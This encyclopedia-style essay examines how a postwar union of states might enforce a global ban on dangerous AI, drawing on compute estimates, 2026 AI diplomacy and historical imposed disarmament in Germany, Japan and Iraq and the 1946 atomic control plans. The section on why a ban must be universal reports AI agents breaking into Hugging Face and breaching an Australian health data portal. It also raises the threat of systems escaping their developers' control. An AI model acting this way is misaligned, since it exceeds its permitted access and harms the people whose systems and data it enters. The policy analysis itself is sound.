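# Enforcing a worldwide ban on dangerous AI after a major war

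## The question and where AI governance stands

Enforcing a worldwide ban on dangerous AI after a major war is a hypothetical problem in international security. In this scenario, a group of states agrees after the war to ban the development of AI that could cause a catastrophe, then tries to enforce the ban worldwide, including on governments that never accepted it. No such group exists, so the evidence on how one might fare is indirect and comes from draft AI treaties, the history of arms control and postwar settlements, and simple models with illustrative numbers.

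The union is the group of states that has agreed to the ban and to enforcing it, whatever its legal form (a treaty organisation, a military alliance, even a federation). A member is a state that the union's rules bind. An outsider is a state that never joined the union or has left it. Non-state groups are companies, criminal networks, sects or research circles that act without a government's backing. A firm that builds a forbidden system on its government's orders is part of that state's programme, so the union's dispute is with the state. Dangerous AI means AI development that the union forbids because it could cause a catastrophe. Proposals differ on where to draw the line, and some draw it at superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind,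 which has little to do with the sense used here. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in The Indian Express, dismisses the change as a rhetorical gesture.

Whether such a union can form, whether it can enforce the ban on its own members, and whether it can restrain everyone else are separate questions, and an arrangement that works for one may work badly for another. Members have agreed to the ban and can pass domestic laws, license data centres and admit inspectors, so the difficulty is catching a government that cheats. Outsiders have agreed to nothing, so the union can influence them only through persuasion, trade, sabotage and force. Non-state groups fall under a member's police if they work on that member's territory, but if they work elsewhere, the union has no authority over the police there. A union that admits nearly every state has few outsiders to restrain, but it has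 probably taken in governments that joined under pressure and do not mean to comply.

### What it takes to build a large AI model

A large AI model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values. In the main stage, developers feed the model text split into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, developers train the model further on tasks such as solving problems and following instructions. The result is a file of numbers. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than training required, so a union that wants to stop a dangerous system has good reason to intervene before training ends.

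One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Producing a guess takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition), and working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

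For a model with one trillion parameters trained on twenty trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 is an AI chip (a specialised processor for training and running large models) often used as the unit of computing capacity. It performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in training, and in practice developers get perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need some 9,500 years to train the model. To finish in ninety days, a developer would need about 39,000 of them.

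Developers use so many chips partly for speed and partly for memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model in this example occupies two terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes twenty-five chips, and training it requires several times as much memory. The chips must also constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links, so developers usually put them in one place or a few. At 700 watts each, 39,000 chips draw around 27 megawatts, not counting cooling. Ordinary computer processors could do the same calculations, but they do comparatively few at a time, while an AI chip performs thousands of multiplications in parallel.

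All this gives those enforcing a ban something physical to control. The Indian Express columnist calls advanced semiconductors the industry's "principal physical choke point" and proposes that developers notify others of large training runs in advance. A training threshold, the amount of computation above which a run needs monitoring or becomes illegal, follows the same reasoning. This control weakens over time, however, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

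### Why a ban would have to reach everyone, and the case against one

Proponents of a ban hold that it must be universal because a system that escapes its developer's control would not stay in the developer's country, and the harm would be worldwide. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents (AI systems that act on their own over a network) built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither event was a catastrophe, but the Australian authorities had no say over the safeguards in an American laboratory. Proponents argue that governments would likewise have no say over the safeguards on a far more capable system built in any country that stayed out of the union.

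A worldwide ban could fail even if only a few developers escaped it. Suppose that ten developers remain beyond the union's reach and that each has an independent 2% chance per year of building the forbidden system. The chance that none of them succeeds is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, in a given year and 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, over ten years. The ban would probably fail within the decade even if every member complied. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is questionable. If all ten developers are stuck on the same unsolved technical problem, they are more likely to all fail, and the ban is more likely to last.

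The calculation also suggests that an incomplete ban could be useful. The average wait for the first success would be about a year and a half with fifty such developers and about five and a half years with ten. The four extra years might be very valuable, but only if researchers used them to learn how to control such systems.

Campaigners and some politicians support prohibition. Aguirre (2026), speaking in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation he heads, calls on every country to license AI development and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves its own successors. He also wants countries to shut non-compliant companies out of their markets, a measure that would reach foreign firms without their governments' consent. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives,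 wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Campaigners have also drafted an international agreement on superintelligence. Within the industry, the more common demand is to slow AI development rather than ban it. The Indian Express column reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade unacceptable, and that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to regulate AI and slow its advance.

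Opponents of a ban doubt the danger, think a ban would sacrifice too much, or both. President Trump, who has called the technology "almost completely good", vows to allow no rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to VOA. At the UN in September he likened people who raise concerns about AI to those who warn about climate change. A more careful sceptic could argue that developers can find and repair faults in AI as they have in other technologies, and that a ban would give up medical and scientific advances that would certainly be valuable to avert a disaster that may never come. Some observers also suspect that established companies favour regulation because smaller rivals could not afford to comply with it.

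A ban also faces a security objection. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If he is right, states that obey a ban weaken themselves against those that do not, and a ban without reliable enforcement could be worse than no ban.

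Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone would still be able to correct the first serious failure after it happened. Waiting for evidence is reasonable if they would, but otherwise the evidence would arrive too late to use. People also disagree about how much of AI's benefit depends on the forbidden systems. Aguirre maintains that controllable AI tools can cure diseases and drive discovery, in which case a narrow ban would give up little. People who expect the largest gains to come from the most capable systems will think it gives up far more.

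### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, no binding treaty bans any class of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The official proposal closest to international control is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa and the president of the European Commission, according to the Hindustan Times report *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators sufficient access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification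 (how states check that others keep the rules) and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

A union would need verification and thresholds too. But the leaders did not call for a ban, and their declaration is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The list of signatories in the Hindustan Times report does not include the United States, China, Britain or France. India did not sign either, as The Indian Express column notes. France's absence is harder to interpret because, according to Aguirre, President Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN General Assembly that same week. The declaration remains open for further endorsements.

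The UN's work on computer security suggests how long the rest might take. A group of governmental experts first met on the subject in 2004, and in 2015 set out eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, which the General Assembly later endorsed. The norms are still voluntary, and the Indian Express columnist points out that attacks on critical infrastructure continue with impunity.

The US government opposes international control of AI in principle. On 22 September, the day after the declaration, Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle the technology, according to the Indian Express column. Aguirre notes that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

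The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are talking to each other about AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The two governments' trade negotiators held a first exchange on AI in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both sides agreed to establish a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

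It is unconfirmed whether that round took place, and no public account of it has come to light. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set it for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as forthcoming three days before that date. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in person when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

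Even a successful round would have had modest aims. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people close to the negotiations, expected the two sides to work on a shared definition of "major risk" and on which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very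 unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad.

### Three ways the war could end

A major war could change what governments are willing to accept and what they are able to refuse. How much depends on how the war ends, and three outcomes need separate treatment.

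In the first case, one side wins and occupies the loser, as the Allies did in Germany and Japan in 1945. The victors can then enter any data centre, remove the chips and question the engineers without asking a local government for permission. Enforcement in the defeated country is about as easy as it could be, but it requires a long and expensive occupation, and the problem returns when the troops leave. Occupation also gives the victors no control over neutral states, which were not defeated and may have chips and engineers of their own.

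One side may instead win without occupying the loser, roughly as in the Gulf War of 1991, which left Iraq's government in power. The union can dictate terms, but a government that resents them has to carry them out, and inspectors have to rely on officials who may be hiding what the inspectors are looking for. Such a settlement depends on the threat of renewed force or continued sanctions, and that threat tends to fade as the victors send their armies home and begin to disagree.

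The war may also end with rival powers intact, as the fighting in Korea did in 1953. No one could then impose a ban on the major powers. The rivals might still form a union together if each fears the other's AI more than it values its own, but they would have to agree on every clause soon after fighting each other. Otherwise, the union would be one bloc among several, and the most important country outside it would be a great power with its own data centres, probably its own chip industry, and very possibly nuclear weapons. Each side might also believe that it would have won the war with better AI.

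## Disarmament imposed on defeated states: 1919, 1945 and 1991

Imposed disarmament means arms limits that victors force on a defeated state. The best-documented modern cases are Germany after the First World War, Germany and Japan after the Second, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The victors completely occupied the defeated countries only in 1945. In each case they began with inspection rights that rival great powers have never granted one another, but stopped using them within about a decade.

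| | Germany after 1919 | Germany and Japan after 1945 | Iraq after 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Peace treaty, signed under threat of renewed war | Surrender and military occupation | Security Council resolution, which Iraq accepted to secure a ceasefire |
| Access | Inspectors could go anywhere but relied on German officials | Occupying troops controlled the territory | Inspectors could go anywhere, but Iraqi officials often obstructed them |
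| Who had to act on a breach | The Allied governments together | The local military commander | The Security Council, or states willing to act without it |
| End of control | Last inspectors left in January 1927 | Occupation ended in 1952 (Japan) and 1955 (West Germany) | Inspectors left in December 1998 and came back only for some months before the 2003 invasion |

### Germany after 1919

Article 160 of the *Versailles Treaty* (1919, German Historical Institute) limited the German army to 100,000 men from the end of March 1920. Other articles abolished the general staff and conscription and denied Germany an air force, tanks, submarines and poison gas. Almost all of these rules concerned soldiers and finished weapons, so research remained largely unrestricted. The drafters did not mention rockets, which the German army began working on around 1930.

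Three commissions of Allied officers, one each for the army, the navy and aviation, supervised compliance. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, they could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked, and Germany had to supply documents and labour and pay for everything. The three commissions cost Germany nearly 29 million gold marks. But the inspectors relied on the German government's own declarations to locate depots and arms factories, and the German liaison officers who arranged their visits could warn a site in advance. According to the Department's notes, the holders of war material were uncooperative from the start.

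The commissions still oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of artillery pieces and millions of rifles, and when they left, Germany had no army that could have fought France. They were much less successful against evasion that needed few people or took place abroad. The general staff carried on under the name of the Troop Office. The inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany, but not in other countries. German shipbuilders designed submarines through a company in The Hague. In the Soviet Union, the army trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan, and tested poison gas. The Soviet government had not signed the treaty, wanted German technology and had no reason to protect a settlement that excluded it.

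The Allies knew about some of this and did little. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian revealed secret arms shipments from the Soviet Union to Germany. Nine days later the Allies signed the protocol that withdrew the military commission, and the last inspectors left on 31 January 1927. By then the victors no longer agreed on what to do about breaches. France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Britain had disapproved, and the expense had discouraged French governments from acting alone. Germany had since joined the League of Nations, and Allied leaders cared more about reconciliation than about finding every hidden weapon. The treaty allowed the League's Council to order further investigations, but the Council never did.

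Hitler announced conscription and an air force in March 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland a year later. Nobody used force to stop him, and Britain even signed a naval agreement with Germany in June 1935 that accepted German submarines. Germany's secret work in the 1920s was small, but it preserved trained officers and tested designs, which shortened the country's breakout time (the time from a decision to break the ban to possession of the forbidden system). Better inspection in the 1920s might have lengthened that time somewhat, but it would not have made other governments willing to act in 1935, when the breach was public.

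### Germany and Japan after 1945: a ban on research

In June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France assumed supreme authority in Germany, divided it into four zones and governed it jointly through the Allied Control Council. This allowed them to regulate German laboratories directly, which they did through Law No. 25 of April 1946. The law is the closest precedent for a ban on AI research because it restricted scientific work itself as well as weapons.

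The Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946) treated applied and fundamental research differently. It prohibited mainly military applied research and everything on a list that included applied nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rocket and jet propulsion, and shipbuilding. Work on subjects in a second list needed written permission from the zone commander. That list covered radio communication, industrial explosives, synthetic oil and rubber, and ball bearings, all of which had civilian uses but had also kept the German army fighting.

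Fundamental research, which the law defined as exploratory work aimed at new knowledge, remained mostly legal. The Council banned it if it was mainly military or if it needed installations that, "on account of their size or their special or peculiar construction", would be valuable for military research. A physicist could study the theory of fission, for example, but could not build a large machine to investigate it. This resembles the reasoning behind a training threshold for AI, because the Allies could see how big the apparatus was even though they could not tell from a scientist's questions how the results could be used.

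The law also let the occupiers monitor scientists' work. Only authorised establishments could conduct research, and they had to file reports and admit inspectors. The Control Council required every establishment to register its research and technical staff, but past work on weapons was not in itself a reason to dismiss anyone. The person in charge of a laboratory was answerable for compliance, and the Control Council set penalties from imprisonment to hard labour for life or, in serious cases, death. The CIA's *Research Establishments* lists the applications and reports that laboratories filed in the American zone between 1946 and 1948, which shows that they used the licensing system.

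The law's main weakness was that it covered laboratories but not scientists who had no laboratory to work in. Officials realised this by July 1946, according to *Pushed into Pragmatism* (Hall, 2019), a history of British policy towards German science. Those scientists could find jobs with the Soviets and, to a lesser extent, the French. The British considered imprisoning the most important experts permanently but dismissed the idea as impracticable. Instead they housed some of them with their families in a "transit hotel", gave them extra rations and a small allowance, and asked them to write reports on their research. They had little prospect of a proper job, and Hall finds that the experience made some of them more willing to work for the Soviet Union.

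The victors also wanted the forbidden knowledge for themselves. Lord Jowitt, the British Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords in March 1946 that he would risk employing probable Nazis if they were highly skilled technicians with something new to teach. *Science as Reparations* (Edelstein, 1948) describes a sharp contest between the Soviets and the western Allies for German specialists. Edelstein, who had advised the US Secretary of State on reparations, harshly criticized how the Americans supervised the scientists who stayed. He wrote that officials with little understanding of science approved research projects, and that one of the main prewar research institutions in the American zone had become an officers' club. Scientists in the Soviet zone, by his account, had money, equipment and privileges.

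In Japan the occupiers made a more embarrassing mistake by dismantling the country's four cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for experiments in nuclear physics and medicine. In October 1945 the physicist Yoshio Nishina asked to run one of his for research in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. He had studied fission for the Japanese army during the war, according to Physics Today's *Yoshio Nishina*, so the request was bound to attract attention. The occupation authorities gave permission, then withdrew it after consulting Washington. On 24 November army engineers began dismantling the cyclotrons, which were in Kyoto, Osaka and Tokyo.

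*Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (Low, 2006) traces the order to destroy Japan's cyclotrons to the office of General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project. Groves had asked a member of his staff to "secure" the machines, and someone apparently took this to mean that he wanted them destroyed. Scientists condemned the destruction, and General MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo said the decision had come from higher authority, according to Papers Past's *Ordered from Above*. American troops had also mistaken another piece of equipment in Osaka for a fifth cyclotron.

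The occupation then brought in two American physicists, Gerald Fox and Harry Kelly, to advise on Japanese science. Both had worked on radar during the war, not on the bomb, so, as Low points out, they could not give away nuclear secrets. An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty, because inspectors need to know enough to recognise forbidden work, but those who know most about it could also teach it. Nishina had applied openly for a civilian licence, and his application led to the loss of his machines. As a result, other Japanese scientists avoided anything that might look like a violation. That suited the occupiers in the short run, but the scientists also had little reason to tell them anything.

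Controls on nuclear research in Japan continued nonetheless. In December 1946 the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix “B” of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946) proposed rules that repeated parts of Law No. 25 almost word for word. The rules would have allowed Japan only minute quantities of fissionable material, for basic research and teaching.

### How the Allies gave up control of research

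Some Allied officials had doubted from the start that broad restrictions were wise. A British cabinet paper of November 1945, signed by Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin and quoted in Stamm-Kuhlmann's *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration*, recommended controlling a few fields known to be dangerous and allowing German research "free play" in the rest. The cost of occupation strengthened the case for narrower controls. The British zone cost Britain about £140 million in its first two years, according to Hall, and a Germany that could not do industrial research would take longer to pay its own way.

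The decisive change was that by 1948 Britain and the United States feared the Soviet Union more than Germany, and saw idle German scientists as potential Soviet recruits. Hall argues that the British revived German research largely to keep its scientists out of Soviet hands. The Allies never carried out their decision to dissolve the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's leading research organisation. Oexle's *British Roots of the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* recounts that all three western powers had recognised its successor, the Max Planck Society, by July 1949.

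The western Allies' legal powers over German disarmament lasted longer than their determination to use them. When they allowed a West German government to take office in 1949, the occupation terms in the Federal Register (1949) still reserved Allied authority over disarmament, "including related fields of scientific research". A July 1951 letter from the US embassy in London, held in CIA files (CIA, 1951), relays a Professor Norman's worry about what would happen after a peace treaty, since the new German constitution guaranteed freedom of research. West Germany became sovereign in May 1955, and Ritter, in *Big Science in Germany*, dates the end of the bans on applied nuclear physics, aerodynamics and rocket research to that year. *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation* notes that the ban on building reactors and producing uranium metal was not expressly lifted until 1 January 1960, though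 the government had set up a ministry for atomic affairs in October 1955.

Japan's controls ended sooner. Ernest Lawrence, the American inventor of the cyclotron, visited in 1951 and persuaded reluctant occupation officials to let Japanese physicists build a new one. They finished a small machine in Tokyo in 1952, the year the occupation ended.

Neither country used its freedom to build nuclear weapons. In October 1954, as part of the agreements that brought it into NATO, West Germany promised its allies that it would not manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. This promise, which a German government had negotiated and accepted, was the most durable restraint on German weapons. By then, West Germany had American protection and good reasons to keep its word.

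### Iraq after 1991

Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and all work on nuclear weapons, including research and development. A new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already inspected civilian nuclear sites around the world, handled the nuclear part. An oil embargo would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

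The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s and reported nothing amiss. Within months of the 1991 ceasefire, inspectors discovered that Iraq also had a large undeclared programme, which it had expanded after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Engineers were enriching uranium with calutrons, big electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s and later largely declassified. Western intelligence agencies had not expected anyone to use such an old and inefficient method. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

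Biological weapons took longer to uncover. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted loading them into bombs and missiles only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August. Although the inspectors had aircraft, laboratories and a legal right to go anywhere, they needed four years and information that emerged after a defection to establish what a medium-sized country had done.

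In the summer of 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed much of its forbidden arsenal and kept poor records. When it later admitted this, UNSCOM could excavate the pits and count fragments, but it could not fully account for the weapons. Governments that distrusted Saddam took each gap in the accounts as a sign of hidden weapons, which was reasonable given how often his officials had lied.

Meanwhile, the victors' coalition split over sanctions. Russia, France and China wanted to ease them. American officials indicated that sanctions should remain while Saddam was in power, whatever the inspectors concluded, so Iraq had less to gain from compliance than the resolution implied. In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating and withdrew its staff, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi targets for four days. The bombing punished Iraq for obstructing the inspectors, but they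 did not return for almost four years.

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, as an American army assembled nearby. They had found no revived weapons programme when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no significant stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam had hoped to recover some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. Disarmament had largely worked, but Iraq had not convinced the United States, which went to war partly over weapons that did not exist. A union that relies on force would run the same risk whenever it had to judge whether a secretive government still had banned capabilities.

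### Does the victor have to bind itself too?

In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry compares the orders that followed the major wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945, as well as the Cold War, to explain why some postwar settlements last. He argues that the leading victor has far more power than it will have later, because other countries will recover. It could use this power to dominate them, but constant coercion would drain its resources and invite resistance. Weaker states fear that the victor will either dominate them or abandon them. Both sides can therefore gain from a bargain in which the victor joins institutions that limit how it uses its power and give others a say. In return, the others accept an order that will keep serving the victor's interests after its advantage has faded. Ikenberry calls the victor's part of the bargain "strategic restraint".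 He thinks democracies can promise it more credibly, since foreigners can see how they make decisions and can try to influence them.

Ikenberry was writing about international order in general, so disarmament is only a partial test of his theory. Germany's disarmament after 1919 fits the theory fairly well. The military part of the Versailles treaty presented the limits on Germany's forces as a step towards "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". No such limitation followed on land or in the air, and German governments complained about this for years. When Hitler left the Geneva disarmament conference in October 1933, he cited Germany's unequal treatment. He would surely have rearmed anyway, but many people in Britain thought the complaint was fair, which made them less willing to enforce the treaty.

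Resolution 687 similarly described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction, but no regional agreement followed. It is harder to say whether the lack of one mattered, because Saddam feared Iran and his own population, and he might have behaved the same way even if all his neighbours had disarmed.

The settlement of 1945 is the most successful of the three and the hardest to interpret. The United States gave West Germany and Japan protection and access to its markets, and West Germany a seat in NATO, much as Ikenberry would recommend. But the victors kept their own rockets and nuclear programmes while forbidding these technologies to the defeated states, and the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have bound the victors too, failed. Realist critics such as Randall Schweller attribute the stability of the western order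 to American power and the Soviet threat rather than to institutions. The German and Japanese cases cannot show which explanation is right, because generous terms, American troops and a common enemy all arrived within a few years of one another. They do suggest that a defeated country may accept unequal rules for a long time if someone else guarantees its security.

### What carries over to AI

The most important difference is that the members of a postwar union would probably have the banned technology themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that does not assume a war, proposes a halt that the United States and China would both enforce and obey. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for such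 a halt, and they acknowledge that the plan would mean surrendering the American lead.

Victors might prefer to do what the Allies did with German rockets, which would mean seizing the loser's models and chips, hiring its engineers and continuing the work at home. Whether that would count as success depends on what the ban is for. Moving the project to a friendlier country removes much of the danger if the main concern is that a hostile government will misuse powerful AI, but not if it is that nobody can control such a system, because the same accident could happen in the new country. If a union's members disagree about this, they would probably find out when they first had to decide whether to dismantle a captured data centre or use it.

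Law No. 25 shows that occupiers can license research across a whole country. Its rule about large installations could easily be adapted to data centres, but it would be less reliable for AI, because AI researchers can find methods that need fewer chips, whereas physicists could not make up for the lack of a cyclotron with better ideas. That is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as computation, and check on it through interviews and whistleblowers. Expertise would also be harder to contain. A German rocket engineer who wanted to work for the Soviet Union had to travel there or to the Soviet zone, and border guards might stop him. An AI researcher could help a foreign laboratory from home over the internet, so the union would have even more reason than the British had to offer such people interesting, lawful work.

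Iraq struggled to prove that it had disarmed, and a country would find it even harder to prove that it had given up a forbidden AI model. Inspectors can dig up the scrap metal from destroyed missiles, but a deleted model leaves almost no evidence, and no government could prove that it had not kept a copy on a hard drive. A sensible union would decide in advance what evidence it would accept, and would put more weight on whether a country has enough chips to train or run a forbidden model, because chips can be counted.

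The remaining problem is how long imposed controls last. Military inspectors worked in Germany for about seven years after the Versailles treaty came into force, Law No. 25 was nine years old when West Germany became sovereign, and UNSCOM operated in Iraq for less than eight years. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but in none of them did the victors sustain their original controls for anything close to the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last. Imposed control might be enough if researchers needed only five or ten years to learn how to make advanced AI safe. A longer ban would need governments in the defeated countries that wanted to keep it, as West Germany's wanted to keep its weapons pledge. Those governments would find the ban hard to defend at home if the victors were still building what they had forbidden.

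## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

The controls on Germany, Japan and Iraq applied only to defeated countries. In June 1946, nine months after the end of the Second World War, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put its own bombs and the industry that produced them under a world authority.

The talks took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had created in January with its first resolution. To prepare an American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three senior executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

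### Why inspection alone would fail

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that none would be enough. The same mines, enrichment plants and reactors can supply either power stations or bombs. If a treaty banned only bombs, a government could legally build almost everything it needed to make them, and inspectors would have to guess what it planned to do next.

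Inspection would also be an enormous job. The consultants cite an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Yet inspectors would need to know at least as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle unfamiliar to them. Iraq's calutrons later escaped notice even though they worked on a familiar principle, because nobody expected anyone to use it.

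The consultants worried most about rivalry between countries. If every country ran its own atomic industry, each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

### An authority that owns the dangerous plants

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would do the dangerous work itself. The report defined an activity as dangerous if it helped with obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 from it, or making a weapon from the result. So only the Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, enrich it, run plutonium-producing reactors or study atomic explosives.

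Governments and companies could use radioactive tracers and small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that makes it unsuitable for bombs until someone removes it. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as the science changed, and denaturing soon proved less reliable than they had hoped. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a weapon made with reactor-grade plutonium, which was supposed to be unsuitable for bombs.

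The Authority's monopoly would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to prove intent. The consultants called this a "red light". The method depended on uranium being indispensable for making atomic energy on a large scale. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if the energy could come from clay or iron.

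The Authority would also be a research organisation and an engineering service, so that it could attract capable staff. These staff would advise each country's power stations and learn what was going on in that country as they did so. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let them in.

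A government might still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not think UN guards could stop a large country from doing this. They instead proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would gain much from a seizure. A seizure would be obvious at once, and other governments could respond by taking over similar plants within their own borders.

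Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, estimated that a country might build a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The seizure would be a useful warning only if other governments could confirm the breach, decide what to do and carry it out before the bomb was ready. If, for example, these steps took one, three and six months, the governments would have two months to spare. If secret preparation had cut the twelve months to six, the first bomb would be ready while they were still assembling their forces.

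A drawback of spreading the plants was that a country with an Authority plant on its territory could build a bomb much sooner than one starting from nothing, which Baruch thought might need several years. The plan would have given every major country a similar breakout time, which is fairer than an American monopoly but not obviously safer.

Some of this could work for AI. A union could make it illegal to own a large unlicensed data centre, whatever the owner's purpose, so that the data centre itself would be evidence of a violation. But in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the 1946 plan's lessons for AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out that private companies develop most AI and that it is already in use throughout the economy, whereas in the 1940s states controlled nuclear technology and had built only a few plants. Neither ownership by an authority nor moving the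 project to a friendlier country would protect against a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan to the UN. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not agree to eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

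In his speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the Authority and most of its functions but added punishment. The consultants had wanted to give other countries early warning and leave them to take "appropriate action". Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences: possessing a bomb, possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He suggested that individuals could also face trial, as German leaders were then doing at Nuremberg.

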